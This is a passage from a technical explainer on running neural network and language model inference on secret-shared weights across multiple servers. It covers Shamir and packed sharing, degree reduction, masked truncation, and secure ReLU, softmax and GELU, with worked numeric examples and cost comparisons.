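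Each additional pair of servers multiplies the storage by between three and four. With only a handful of servers, the faster arithmetic can be worth the extra storage. Baccarini and colleagues measured three-server operations that ran 10 to 33 times faster than equivalents over a finite field, and with seven servers some operations were at least twice as fast. They expect their method to be used only with a small number of servers. An owner could reasonably choose either scheme with three or five servers, but would have no real choice with eleven or more.

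Replicated sharing also has a supporting role inside Shamir-based systems. Cramer, Damgård and Ishai, in *Share conversion, pseudorandom secret-sharing and applications to secure distributed computing*, showed that servers can turn replicated pieces into Shamir shares of the same secret without exchanging any messages. Each server multiplies its pieces by public constants and adds up the results. In the three-server example:

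- Server 1 computes 90 × 1/2 + 75 × 2/3 = 95.
- Server 2 computes 40 × (−1) + 75 × 1/3 = −15, which is 86 modulo 101.
- Server 3 computes 40 × (−2) + 90 × (−1/2) = −125, which is 77 modulo 101.

The values 95, 86 and 77 lie on the line 104 − 9z, which equals 104, or 3 modulo 101, at z = 0. Each constant comes from a line that equals 1 at z = 0 and 0 at the server that lacks the corresponding piece. For the piece 90, which server 2 lacks, the line is 1 − z/2.

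If the pieces are seeds for a pseudorandom generator instead of parts of a weight, the servers can expand them repeatedly and convert the results into shared random numbers with no further communication. Even with 21 servers and t = 11, each server would store only about three megabytes of 16-byte seeds. But each server would have to run the generator 184,756 times for every new random number, so this method too is practical only for small groups.

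### Packing several secrets into one polynomial

Shamir's scheme uses a polynomial with t coefficients to hide a single number. Packed sharing hides k numbers in one polynomial. *Unconditional Communication-Efficient MPC via Hall's Marriage Theorem*, by Goyal, Polychroniadou and Song, credits the technique to Matthew Franklin and Moti Yung (1992). The owner chooses k public positions that are not server numbers, such as 0, −1 and −2, and picks a random polynomial of degree at most d whose value at each position is a different one of the k secrets. The servers receive its values at 1 to n, as before. In the notation used so far, d = t−1, and d+1 shares recover all k secrets.

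The same proof of secrecy works for k secrets per polynomial, except that a guess at all the secrets now supplies k points. Adding d−k+1 shares brings the total to the d+1 points that determine the polynomial. Any d−k+1 servers therefore learn nothing about the secrets, but the guarantee does not cover larger groups. With n = 21 and d = 10, a polynomial with one secret protects it from ten colluding servers, while a polynomial with five secrets protects them from only 10 − 5 + 1 = 6.

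Each colluder after the sixth gives the group one linear equation that the five secrets must satisfy.

Suppose the owner packs the weights 3 and −2 at positions 0 and −1, using a polynomial of degree 2 modulo 101. The polynomial 3 + 15z + 10z² works, since its value at −1 is 3 − 15 + 10 = −2. Server 1 receives 28 and server 2 receives 73. Here d−k+1 = 1, so each share reveals nothing by itself. If the two servers collude, they can compute 3 × 28 − 73 = 11. For any packed weights u and v, this combination equals 3u − v, so the servers learn a linear equation relating the two weights.

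The weights could still be any of 101 pairs. If the servers also know that both weights are whole numbers between −5 and 5, only four pairs satisfy 3u − v = 11: (2, −5), (3, −2), (4, 1) and (5, 4). Real weights tend to cluster around zero, so an owner should treat d−k+1 as the limit on colluders and not rely on the shares still missing to protect the weights.

In return, each server stores one field element for every k weights. With k = 5, the network with 100 million weights takes 80 megabytes per server instead of 400. The query does not shrink in convolutional layers, where Zhang and colleagues pack the weights at the same position in k different filters (the small grids that slide across the image) and pair them with k copies of the same pixel. The client therefore still sends one share per pixel to each server. Their packed protocol completed VGG16 with 63 parties, while the unpacked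 one ran out of memory.

They went as far as packing k = 29 secrets into each polynomial with 63 parties, which protects against only three colluders. Seven servers tolerate the same number without packing. Similarly, 21 servers with five secrets per polynomial tolerate six colluders, as would 13 servers without packing, but an attacker who needs seven servers has more to choose from among the 21. The 21 packed servers do store less, about 1.7 gigabytes in total compared with 5.2 for the 13. Packing makes most sense when the number of parties is fixed for another reason, as in Zhang and colleagues' setting, where the parties hold the inputs. An owner who rents servers and mainly wants protection against collusion would often do better to rent fewer and leave the secrets unpacked.

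## Computing linear layers on shares

In a linear layer, the servers can add secrets without exchanging messages because adding the sharing polynomials does not raise their degree. Multiplying two secrets multiplies their polynomials, which raises the degree, so the servers must then perform a degree reduction.

### Addition and public constants

Let the polynomials f and g hide two secrets. Server i adds its two shares and gets f(i) + g(i), a point on the polynomial f + g. This polynomial equals the sum of the secrets at zero and still has degree at most t−1, so any t servers can recover the sum. In the example with p = 101 and t = 2, the client's input 5 has the shares 25, 45 and 65, and its input 4 has the shares 54, 3 and 53. The servers' sums are 79, 48 and 17, which lie on the line 9 + 70z.

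Multiplying a shared value by a public constant, or adding one to it, is just as easy. If every server triples its share of the input 5, the results are 75, 34 and 94, which lie on the line 15 + 60z and are therefore shares of 15. To add a public constant, every server adds it to its share, which raises the whole polynomial by that amount.

A layer with public weights needs no communication between the servers. In the lecture slides *Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Asharov makes this point for multiplication by any public matrix. An owner who had retrained only the last few layers of a published model could therefore leave the published weights in the clear. The servers would then exchange messages only for the activation functions in the published layers and for the retrained layers, whose weights are secret.

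### Multiplying two secrets

When server i multiplies its shares, it gets f(i)·g(i), a point on the polynomial f·g. Its value at zero is the product of the secrets, but its degree is 2t−2 instead of t−1. A polynomial of degree 2t−2 has 2t−1 coefficients, so recovering the product takes 2t−1 shares.

The servers can now compute the weighted sum 3·5 − 2·4 from the shares they already hold.

| Server | First weight × first input | Second weight × second input | Sum modulo 101 |
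|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 × 25 = 325 | 5 × 54 = 270 | 90 |
| 2 | 23 × 45 = 1035 | 12 × 3 = 36 | 61 |
| 3 | 33 × 65 = 2145 | 19 × 53 = 1007 | 21 |

Modulo 101, the results 90, 61 and 21 lie on the parabola 7 + 38z + 45z². The interpolation weights 3, −3 and 1 give 270 − 183 + 21 = 108, which reduces to 7. Two servers are no longer enough, because a straight line through the points from servers 1 and 2 gives 2 × 90 − 61 = 119, which reduces to 18 instead of 7.

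The method therefore needs n ≥ 2t−1 servers. Since up to t−1 of them may collude, the colluders must be fewer than half. Asharov and Lindell (2011) explain in *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* that if half or more colluded, the product polynomial would have degree at least n, and all n shares together would not determine it.

*Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson, 1988) showed that no way of multiplying can remove this limit if secrecy must hold against an adversary with unlimited computing power. If half the servers could collude, the two halves would amount to two parties, and two parties cannot compute even the logical AND of their private bits with that kind of secrecy. Systems that tolerate a dishonest majority therefore have to assume that some mathematical problem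 is hard.

The servers also have to reduce the polynomial's degree after each layer of multiplications, because each further multiplication by a shared secret adds t−1 to it. Reconstructing a product of three secrets therefore takes 3t−2 shares, and a product of eleven takes 11(t−1) + 1. With t = 11, that is 111 servers, compared with 21 for a single multiplication.

The servers need to reduce the degree only once per output. The sum in the table contains two products, and its polynomial still has degree 2, because adding polynomials does not raise the degree. For a weighted sum of 784 pixels, each server likewise adds up its 784 products locally, and the servers then reduce the degree of the total. They can also add the layer's constant b before the reduction, provided the owner has encoded it with twice the usual number of fractional bits to match the products.

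### Resharing

The 1988 protocol reduces the degree by having every server split its own result into new shares. Asharov presents a simplified version by Gennaro, Rabin and Rabin. In the example, server 1 hides 90 in a random line, say 90 + 6z, server 2 hides 61 in 61 + 20z, and server 3 hides 21 in 21 + 30z. Each server then sends the other two their points on its line.

Server 1 now holds 96, 81 and 51, one point from each line. It combines them with the interpolation weights and gets 3 × 96 − 3 × 81 + 51 = 96. In the same way, server 2 gets 84 from 1, 0 and 81, and server 3 gets 72 from 7, 20 and 10. These three results lie on the line 7 − 12z, so any two servers can again recover 7. The method works because interpolation is a weighted sum with public weights, and the servers can compute such a sum on shares.

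Each server sends n−1 numbers per output. With three servers that is only two, but with 63 it is 62.

### The Damgård–Nielsen method

Damgård and Nielsen's *Scalable and Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation* (2007) gave a method whose traffic per server hardly depends on n. Each server sends one masked number to a coordinating server, called the king, which sends one number back to each.

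The servers first need shares of a random mask r that none of them knows. They need these shares in two forms, one on a polynomial of degree t−1 and one on a polynomial of degree 2t−2. The pair is called a random double sharing. In the example the mask is 40. The line 40 + 3z gives the degree-1 shares 43, 46 and 49, and the parabola 40 + 11z + 5z² gives the degree-2 shares 56, 82 and 17. The servers then reduce the degree of 90, 61 and 21 as follows:

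1. Each server adds its degree-2 share of the mask to its result. Modulo 101, the sums are 45, 42 and 38.
2. The servers send these to the coordinator, which interpolates: 3 × 45 − 3 × 42 + 38 = 47.
3. The coordinator sends 47 to every server.
4. Each server subtracts its degree-1 share of the mask from 47. The results are 4, 1 and 99.

The number 47 is the output 7 hidden by the random mask 40. The new shares 4, 1 and 99 lie on the line 7 − 3z, so they are an ordinary 2-out-of-3 sharing of the output. The servers can feed these shares into the next layer.

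The coordinator receives enough points to work out the whole parabola, which, as Asharov and Lindell point out, can typically be factored into the two polynomials that were multiplied. The degree-2 form of the mask changes every coefficient, so the coordinator sees 47 + 49z + 50z² instead of the unmasked 7 + 38z + 45z². The servers subtract the degree-1 form at the end, which leaves them with a line.

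The coordinator needs no more trust than any other server, and it may be one of the t−1 colluders. However, it does more work. With 63 servers, it receives 62 field elements and sends 62 for every output, while each of the others sends and receives one. On average, each server sends just under two field elements per output.

Damgård and Nielsen used this step only in preprocessing, to make what are now called Beaver triples: shares of random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply x by y during a query, the servers open u = x + a and v = y + b, then locally compute uv − u·b − v·a + c. Both openings use polynomials of degree t−1, so t servers are enough for them, and a linear layer could continue after some of the others had dropped out. But the servers must open a masked copy of every factor in a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues and most later systems instead apply the four steps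 directly to the layer's output, which takes one opening regardless of the sum's length.

### Making the masks in batches

To make double sharings, every server picks a random number and splits it twice, once with each degree. The servers then use a public matrix to combine the n sharings into n−t+1 masks, as with ordinary masks. With three servers and t = 2, the matrix has the rows (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 3). If the servers pick 12, 9 and 19, the first mask is 12 + 9 + 19 = 40 and the second is 12 + 2 × 9 + 3 × 19 = 87. Each server applies the same two rows to its shares, separately for each degree, and gets shares of both masks.

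Server 1 knows only its own number, 12. For any pair of masks it might guess, exactly one pair of numbers from the other two servers would produce it, so to server 1 the masks look random and unrelated. The general construction uses a Vandermonde matrix, whose rows are the powers of distinct numbers. Any n−t+1 of its columns form an invertible matrix, so the same argument holds for any t−1 colluding servers.

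With n = 2t−1, each server sends 2(n−1) field elements per batch, and the batch yields t masks. With 21 servers, each sends 40 elements for 11 masks, or about 3.6 elements per mask. This ratio approaches 4 as n grows.

A pseudorandom generator reduces what each server sends to about one element per mask. When n = 2t−1, the secret and the shares of the other n−1 servers determine a polynomial of degree 2t−2. The server that deals the sharing can therefore let the others expand their shares from short seeds, compute its own share from theirs and the secret, and send nothing. For the sharing of degree t−1, it must still send t−1 shares, so each server sends t−1 elements for a batch of t masks.

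Goyal, Li and colleagues, in *ATLAS* (2021), halved the communication needed to prepare double sharings without relying on a generator. Their coordinator sends back fresh shares of the opened value instead of the value itself. If the coordinator is honest, the colluders see only t−1 random shares, so the mask need not be secret from them. Only the masks on values that a colluding coordinator opens have to be independent. The servers therefore take turns as coordinator and expand t−1 double sharings into n, any t−1 of which are independent.

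The table gives the approximate number of field elements that each server sends per output when n = 2t−1.

| Method | Before the query | During the query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resharing | 0 | n−1 | n−1 |
| Damgård and Nielsen | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Damgård and Nielsen, with a generator | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Goyal and colleagues also use a generator, which reduces the total to two. The middle column matters most to a user waiting for an answer, and the three lower rows have the same value in that column.

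### Fully connected and convolutional layers

One of the digit-recognition networks that Liu and colleagues test has 784 inputs and three fully connected layers with 128, 128 and 10 outputs. A query takes 118,016 multiplications but only 266 degree reductions. Each reduction adds two four-byte elements to a server's traffic, so the linear layers account for about two kilobytes per server. With 63 servers, Liu and colleagues measured about 70 kilobytes per server for the whole query. According to their formulas, almost all the remaining traffic comes from the 256 activation functions.

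The reductions within a layer do not depend on each other, so the servers do them all in one round, consisting of a message to the coordinator and its reply. Three linear layers therefore take three rounds, regardless of how many outputs each layer has.

Every server performs all 118,016 multiplications on its own shares, so five servers together do five times as many multiplications as one unprotected server.

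In a convolutional layer, the traffic depends on the number of output positions and filters but not on the size of the filters. Another test network has two convolutional layers, both with 16 filters of 5 × 5. The first slides them over a 28 × 28 image and produces 24 × 24 × 16 = 9,216 outputs, each the sum of 25 products. The second works on 16 smaller images at once and produces 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 outputs, each the sum of 400 products. The second layer therefore needs nearly twice as many multiplications as the first but only a ninth of the traffic.

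### Attention

Language models also contain attention layers, in which both factors of a multiplication depend on the client's query. These layers measure how relevant each token (a word or part of a word) is to every other token. The model computes three matrices, Q, K and V, from the text, with one row per token. It multiplies Q by the transpose of K to get a table of scores, turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and multiplies these weights by V.

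An ordinary linear layer computes Q, K and V by multiplying shared inputs by shared weights. In the product of Q and K, neither factor is known before the query arrives. The Damgård–Nielsen method handles this product in the same way, because the servers don't know the weights either and already treat every multiplication as a product of two secrets. They only have to reduce the degree of Q and K before multiplying them, and then reduce the degree of the scores.

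The number of scores is the square of the number of tokens. For 128 tokens with 64 numbers per row, the servers perform about a million multiplications and 16,384 reductions. For 2,048 tokens they need 4.2 million reductions, or 67 megabytes per server at two eight-byte elements per reduction. The servers repeat this in every layer, usually for several sets of Q, K and V, called heads. Long texts therefore take a lot of work even before the harder step of turning scores into weights. When a model generates text one token at a time, each pass after the first takes less work because the new token adds only one row of scores.

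### Packing without wasting the savings

When each server multiplies its shares of two packed polynomials with k secrets each, the result hides k products, one at each position. Zhang and colleagues show that the obvious ways of packing do not achieve the k-fold reduction in a layer's communication that this would suggest.

One of them packs k different queries together. This works for a service with a steady supply of queries, but a client with a single photo would have to fill the other k−1 places with dummy images, and the servers would exchange as many messages as without packing.

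Another approach packs neighbouring inputs of the same query into one polynomial. If one polynomial hides the weights 3 and −2 and another hides the inputs 5 and 4, their product hides 15 and −8 at two different positions, but the layer needs the sum of these values, 7. In a layer with v outputs, the servers end up with v polynomials, each hiding k partial sums. They have to reduce the degree of all v, as they would without packing, and then exchange more messages to add the partial sums inside each polynomial. This approach therefore requires more communication in total than not packing.

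The coordinator can do the adding, since it opens the masked partial sums anyway. Suppose the masks at the two positions are 30 and 10. The coordinator opens 15 + 30 = 45 and −8 + 10 = 2, and adds them to get 47. The servers prepared shares of the total mask, 40, in advance, and they subtract these to get shares of 7. With packed polynomials of degree 2, the product has degree 4, so this takes five servers. The coordinator also packs k finished outputs into each polynomial it sends back.

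Each server therefore sends v shares up and receives only v/k back. Communication per output falls from two elements to 1 + 1/k, so packing can never reduce it by more than half in a fully connected layer. The paper gives the total as (1 + 1/k)uv for a layer with u inputs, but the factor u appears to be a mistake. For a test with 16 input vectors of 128 inputs each, 8,192 outputs and k = 4, that formula would give about 168 megabytes per party, while the count without u gives 1.3 megabytes. Zhang and colleagues measured 1.16 megabytes, compared with 1.70 for the unpacked protocol. Both runs had 21 parties, of which seven could collude.

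Convolutions gain more because each pixel is multiplied by many filters. With Zhang and colleagues' filter packing, the k products in a polynomial belong to k different outputs, so the servers don't have to add across positions. One reduction serves all k outputs, which brings communication down to 2/k elements per output. Zero padding, the border of zeros that many networks put around an image, needs no messages, since the servers can write down shares of k zeros on their own. Packing neighbouring pixels instead would require messages to combine the zeros with the pixels at the edge. In a test with the same number of parties and colluders, traffic for a convolution fell from 0.80 to 0.16 megabytes per party.

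This benchmark covers a single convolution on its own. Each polynomial it outputs packs k different values, but the next convolution needs k copies of each value. To convert them, the servers mask each packed polynomial and open it to the coordinator, which deals k new polynomials, one for each value. This adds about 1 + 1/k elements per output. A convolution that feeds another therefore uses about 1 + 3/k elements per output in total, or 1.75 with k = 4, which is not much better than the unpacked protocol's two. A fully connected layer needs no conversion beforehand, because the owner can pack that layer's weights in the order the outputs arrive.

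Zhang and colleagues test only convolutional networks, but their protocol for convolutions multiplies any k pairs of shared matrices at once. It could also be used for attention, where k heads involve k matrix products of the same shape.

These differences in the linear layers matter less than they seem to for a whole image network. With a 61-bit prime and no packing, a single ReLU requires each server to communicate roughly 370 field elements, so most of the savings from packing come from applying the activation function to k values at a time.

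## Rounding and activation functions on shares

After a linear layer, the servers have to truncate each output and apply the activation function. Truncation depends on the secret output's last digits, and ReLU depends on its sign, so both steps need masked values and shared bits.

### Why the servers cannot divide their shares

Suppose two servers share the secret 5 using the line 5 + 6z modulo 11. Their shares are 0 and 6, and the multipliers 2 and −1 recover the secret, since 2 × 0 − 6 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. If each server halves its share, the new shares are 0 and 3, which reconstruct to −3, or 8. The intended result was 5/2 rounded down, which is 2. The servers get 8 because it equals 5/2 modulo 11, since 2 × 8 = 16, which is 5 modulo 11.

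Field division by 2 gives the right answer when the secret is even. The servers could therefore subtract the secret's remainder before dividing, but getting shares of the remainder requires a comparison, which is slow. Halving each share and rounding down is unreliable because the result depends on the random slope. With the line 4 + 9z, the secret 4 has shares 2 and 0, and their halves, 1 and 0, correctly give 2. With the line 4 + 5z, it has shares 9 and 3, and their rounded halves, 4 and 1, give 7.

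The two servers in SecureML can truncate their additive shares locally, with a small chance of a large error. Local truncation does not work with Shamir's scheme, because the interpolation coefficients magnify each share's rounding error and the sum can wrap around the field many times.

### Truncation with a mask

Liu and colleagues open the value under a random mask r, truncate the masked number in public, and remove the truncated mask. Before the query, the servers prepare a separate sharing of each bit of r. Since r and its truncated version are weighted sums of these bits, each server can compute its shares of both without sending anything.

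In the toy field with p = 127 and two fractional bits, let the weight be 1.5 and the input 1.25. Their encodings are 6 and 5, and the product is 30. The servers need to compute 30/4 = 7.5, rounded to a whole number. Let the mask be 40, or 0101000 in binary.

1. The servers add 32 to the product, which gives 62. This shift makes every permitted value non-negative.
2. They add the mask and open the sum, 102.
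3. They truncate 102 in public. In binary it is 1100110. Dropping the last two digits and copying the leading 1 into the two empty places at the top gives 1111001, or 121.
4. They subtract their shares of the truncated mask, 10, which leaves 111.
5. They correct for wrap-around by adding 31, which gives 142, or 15 modulo 127.
6. They subtract 8, the shift of 32 divided by 4. The result is 7, which decodes to 1.75. The exact product is 1.875.

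The correction in step 5 is needed because 62 and 40 both represent non-negative numbers, but their sum, 102, is in the half of the field that represents negative numbers. Step 3 therefore put two incorrect 1s at the top, which added 96 to the number. Adding 31 cancels this because 96 + 31 = 127. The servers need the correction only when the opened number's top bit is 1 and the mask's top bit is 0. The opened bit is public and the mask's bit is secret-shared, so each server can apply the correction to its own shares without learning whether it was needed.

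If the weight had been −1.5 and the mask 100, the shifted product would have been −30 + 32 = 2, and the servers would again have opened 102. The opened number does not show whether the product was 30 or −30.

The method relies on a Mersenne prime, p = 2^ℓ − 1. The non-negative numbers end at (p−1)/2 = 2^(ℓ−1) − 1, so the top bit is the sign, and truncation is a shift that copies this bit. A wrap-around changes the result by a known amount. The only restriction is that the value must lie between −2^(ℓ−2) and 2^(ℓ−2), which is one bit less than the field can hold. In the toy field the range is −32 to 31, so the product −54 from the earlier example would not fit.

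Without the correction, the gap has to be much larger. Zhang and colleagues use an older method from ABY3, because the newer one would need extra openings and degree reductions on packed shares. By their bound, the older method fails with probability at most 2^k/p for values up to 2^k. With p = 2³¹ − 1 and values up to 2²⁹, up to about one truncation in four could fail. With their 61-bit prime and values up to 2³¹, at most about one in a billion fails. A network with 300,000 truncations per query would then produce a number with a very large error at most about once in 3,600 queries. That error rate is probably acceptable for labelling photographs, but a hospital might want to run an important query twice.

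### What truncation costs

Truncation adds no communication during the query, because the servers use the same mask for it as for degree reduction. This mask needs a sharing of degree 2t−2, which the servers can compute from their shares of the mask's bits. Since a bit equals its own square, each server squares its share of each bit, takes the weighted sum of the results, and adds its share of a random sharing of zero.

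Preparing the shared random bits takes most of the work. For each bit, the servers take a shared random number a, compute and open a², and find its square root between 1 and (p−1)/2. Dividing a by this root gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, and adding 1 and halving turns this into a bit. For example, if a = 100 in the toy field, the servers open 94, whose smaller root is 27. Since 100 equals −27 in this field, the division gives −1 and the bit is 0. The opened square does not reveal the bit because 27 and 100 have the same square.

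Liu and colleagues report that truncation requires three elements per bit, or 93 elements for ℓ = 31. They accept masks that are very slightly non-uniform. Modulo 127, for example, seven 0s and seven 1s both represent zero, so zero is twice as likely as any other mask. With a 31-bit prime, the excess probability of zero is about one in two billion.

The result can differ from the exact truncation by one or two units in the last place, depending on the mask. With 12 fractional bits, two units are about 0.0005. *On Probabilistic Truncation in Privacy-preserving Machine Learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues) lists several widely used platforms that round randomly like this. The servers truncate each weighted sum only once, so the error does not grow with the number of products in the sum, although later layers can amplify it. When two classes have nearly equal scores, a small error can change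 which one the model predicts. *MPCDiff* (2024) searches for inputs on which a secure model and its ordinary version disagree. This is a useful test before deployment because average accuracy can hide such cases.

### Finding the sign of a secret

ReLU depends on the sign of a secret a, which is its top bit. The servers get it from the lowest bit of 2a. If a is non-negative, 2a stays below p and is even. If a is negative, doubling it wraps around once, which subtracts the odd number p and makes the result odd. In the toy field, 5 becomes 10, while −5, stored as 122, becomes 244 − 127 = 117.

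To find this lowest bit, the servers open y = 2a + r, where r is a new mask with shared bits. If the addition did not wrap around, 2a is odd exactly when only one of y and r is odd. If it did wrap around, which happens exactly when y is smaller than r, the answer flips.

For a = −5 and r = 40, the sum is 157, so y = 30. Both 30 and 40 are even, but 30 is smaller than 40, so the parity flips and 2a is odd. The secret is therefore negative. If a were 5 and r were 20, the servers would also open 30, but y would not be smaller than r, so 2a would be even and the secret non-negative.

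The servers still have to compare the public number y with the secret mask r, using only shares of r's bits:

1. They mark the positions where the bits differ. For 30 = 0011110 and 40 = 0101000, the marks are 0110110. Since y's bits are public, each server either keeps its share of r's bit or subtracts it from 1.
2. From the top down, they compute whether a difference has appeared so far. The result is 0111111.
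3. They subtract each bit's left-hand neighbour from it, which leaves a 1 only at the highest difference: 0100000.
4. At that position y has a 0, so r must have a 1 and is the larger number.

Only step 2 takes communication. "A difference has appeared" is the opposite of "all bits so far are equal", so the servers can compute it from running products of bits that are 1 where y and r agree. Liu and colleagues do this in a single round by multiplying each bit by a random non-zero number, chosen to cancel in the running products, and opening the results. But a zero bit stays zero after the multiplication, so the opened numbers reveal where y and r differ, and every server can work out the mask and then a itself. Zhang and colleagues use a tree of ordinary multiplications, which keeps the bits hidden and takes about log₂ℓ rounds.

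### The cost of ReLU and max pooling

The servers now have shares of two bits, b and c. Bit b is 1 if y and r differ in their lowest bit, and c is 1 if y is smaller than r. The secret a is negative exactly when b and c differ, so (b − c)² is 1 for a negative secret and 0 otherwise, and ReLU(a) = a − a(b − c)².

This formula requires two multiplications in a row, but Liu and colleagues do both in one round. The servers open u = (b − c)² + s, where s is a random mask, and at the same time compute shares of s·a. Each server then multiplies its share of a by the public number u and subtracts its share of s·a, which leaves a share of a(b − c)².

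In the published version, a ReLU takes three rounds and 6 + 2ℓ field elements per server: two to open y, 2ℓ for the comparison and four for the final step. For ℓ = 31 this is 68 elements, or 272 bytes. Preparation takes another 2 + 10ℓ = 312 elements.

For max pooling, the servers compare the values in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one is left. Finding the maximum of m values takes m−1 ReLUs in log₂m stages, so the published version needs 3·log₂m rounds. The table gives the resource use per server for the 31-bit prime, for both the published version and the repaired one, which uses the multiplication tree.

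| Operation | Rounds, published | Elements, published | Rounds, repaired | Elements, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication with truncation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| ReLU | 3 | 68 | 7 | about 160 |
| Maximum of 4 values | 6 | 204 | 14 | about 480 |
| Maximum of 128 values | 21 | 8,636 | 49 | about 20,300 |

When a network applies ReLU and then max pooling, the servers can swap the two steps without changing the result, because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. For a window of four values, the servers then compute one ReLU instead of four, and still need three comparisons to find the maximum. In Liu and colleagues' largest test network, the swap reduces the number of comparisons from 18,020 to 10,340. At 272 bytes each, the remaining comparisons account for the 2.8 megabytes per server that Liu and colleagues measured. The repaired comparison would raise this to about 6.6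 megabytes. An owner who can retrain the network could also replace max pooling with average pooling, which needs only additions and a truncation.

Packing several secrets into one polynomial reduces the traffic further, but by a smaller factor than the number of secrets packed. Each secret has its own public y, so even multiplying by the public bits raises the polynomial's degree and requires another degree reduction. Zhang and colleagues' packed ReLU therefore takes four more rounds. Packing four secrets per polynomial cut the traffic for 4,096 ReLUs on 21 servers from 17.0 to 7.8 megabytes per server. The time fell from 12.6 to 10.3 seconds on a simulated wide-area network but rose from 1.6 to 2.1 seconds on a local one.

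Duan and colleagues avoid the bitwise comparison by opening the secret multiplied by a random number, which is more efficient but reveals when the secret is zero. Another option is to replace ReLU with a polynomial, which needs only multiplications. The network then usually has to be retrained, since a polynomial that approximates ReLU closely near zero can be far off for larger inputs.

### Softmax

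Language models need smoother functions than ReLU. Softmax is the step that turns a row of attention scores x₁, …, xₘ into weights. The weight of xᵢ is e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. The servers can build this from simpler steps:

1. Find the largest score with a tournament and subtract it from every score. This leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the exponentials between 0 and 1.
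2. Approximate each exponential, for example with e^x ≈ (1 + x/256)^256, which takes eight squarings.
3. Add up the exponentials and compute the reciprocal of the sum.
4. Multiply each exponential by this reciprocal.

For x = −2, the formula in step 2 gives 0.1343, while the true value is 0.1353. If a row has only the scores 0 and −2, the smaller weight becomes 0.1184 instead of 0.1192. More squarings would make the formula more accurate but also magnify rounding errors. With 12 fractional bits, an error of one unit before the eight squarings grows to about 6% of the result. The formula also fails for very low scores. For x = −510 it gives 0.1343 again, although the true value is practically zero, so a system that allows such scores has to cut them off with another comparison.

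To compute the reciprocal of a sum s, the servers can start with a guess y and repeatedly replace it with y(2 − sy). With s = 4 and a first guess of 0.2, this gives 0.24, then 0.2496, then 0.2499994. Each repetition takes two multiplications, one after the other. The servers must choose the first guess without access to the value of s, but s always lies between 1 and the number of scores, m, because the largest score contributes e⁰ = 1. With 128 scores, a first guess of 1/128 always works. In the worst case, s = 1, ten repetitions reduce the error to about 0.03%.

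Finding the maximum takes the most communication. Each comparison requires sending about 160 field elements, while the eight squarings together require 16 per score. A tournament among the 128 scores in a row takes 127 comparisons and 49 rounds. Comparing all pairs at once would take far fewer rounds but 8,128 comparisons.

### GELU and normalisation

GELU, a common activation function in language models, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal random number is below x. It is close to 0 for very negative inputs and close to x for large positive ones, so the servers can approximate it with 0 below −3, x above 3, and a polynomial in between. At −3 the true value is −0.004, so the cut-offs cause little error. The servers compare the shared x with −3 and 3 to get a shared bit for each piece, which is 1 only if that piece applies. They compute all three pieces, multiply each by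 its bit, and add the results, so no server learns which piece applied.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent each token so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1. The average is a sum times a public constant, and computing the variance requires a round of squarings. To divide by the square root of the variance v, the servers can approximate 1/√v by repeatedly replacing a guess y with y(3 − vy²)/2. For v = 4 and a first guess of 0.4, this gives 0.472, 0.4977 and 0.49998, approaching 1/√4 = 0.5.

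This adds little communication because each token needs only one inverse square root per normalisation. The range of the numbers is a bigger problem. The language model BERT-base represents each token by 768 numbers. In Liu and colleagues' format, a sum must stay below 32 before truncation, so their squares would have to average less than about 0.04. The servers would have to scale the numbers down first or use the 61-bit prime.

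### Lookup tables for two servers

A lookup table avoids both comparisons and approximations. For example, the ReLU table modulo 5 is 0, 1, 2, 0, 0 for the inputs 0 to 4, where 3 and 4 represent −2 and −1. Before the query, the servers prepare a shared copy of the table, rotated by a secret mask. With a mask of 4, the rotated table is 1, 2, 0, 0, 0. For the input 2, the servers open the masked input, 2 + 4 = 6, which is 1 modulo 5, and each takes its share of entry 1, counting from 0. These shares combine to give 2, the correct output.

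This works for any number of servers, but a table for a 31-bit prime would have two billion entries, and each lookup needs a new table. Function secret sharing compresses the table into two short keys, one for each of two servers. Each server evaluates its key on the opened number and gets a share of the answer. *FuseFSS* uses such keys to test which interval the secret lies in and to fetch shares of the polynomial coefficients for that interval. It applies the same method to GELU, exponentials, reciprocals and inverse square roots.

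*FuseFSS* compares its speed with Sigma's, an earlier system of the same type, on a 128-token BERT-base query. Softmax took 356 milliseconds in Sigma and 160 in FuseFSS, while GELU took 212 and 43. About half of FuseFSS's softmax time went into finding the maximum, which requires comparing several secrets with each other and so does not fit a table with one input.

The fixed-point version was about as accurate as the ordinary one, scoring between 0.25 points lower and 0.59 points higher across 13 combinations of model and task. But these tasks involved only making a classification or filling in a single missing word. In a long generated text, one changed word can alter everything after it, so the results are weaker evidence about accuracy in chatbots.

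The fraction of inference time spent on these functions depends on the system. *SecureRouter* cites an earlier finding that GELU and softmax account for more than 77% of secure inference time, and saves time by sending easier queries to smaller models. In *FuseFSS*'s measurements of BERT-base, non-linear functions and rescaling took 56% of the time in Sigma and 42% in *FuseFSS*.

*FuseFSS* and *SecureRouter* both work with exactly two servers, so their speeds do not carry over to a t-out-of-n scheme. The servers in *FuseFSS* can use each key only once. One BERT-base query uses 13.7 gigabytes of keys, and 64 tokens on LLaMA-7B use 134 gigabytes.

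With Shamir's scheme and the repaired comparison, the same BERT-base query would take about 2.3 million comparisons for the softmax maxima and 9.4 million for GELU. These comparisons would generate roughly 7 gigabytes of traffic per server with the 31-bit prime and 34 with the 61-bit one, compared with 0.9 gigabytes for the whole query in *FuseFSS*. Packing or the mixed sharings of Li and colleagues would probably reduce these figures several times, at least for servers that follow the protocol. For servers that may cheat, *SMASH* reports that traffic for the non-linear functions in earlier frameworks grows with the square of the number of servers. Running a language model across many independent companies therefore takes far more traffic for the activation functions than running it across two.

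## How the privacy guarantee is stated and proved

The guarantee is that t−1 servers learn nothing about the weights or the query, even if they pool everything they see. Cryptographers make "nothing" precise by comparing the protocol with an imaginary trusted party. The owner privately gives this party the weights, and the client privately gives it the query. The party runs the network, gives the client the answer and reveals nothing else to anyone. A protocol is private if colluders learn no more from it than they would if the trusted party ran the network.

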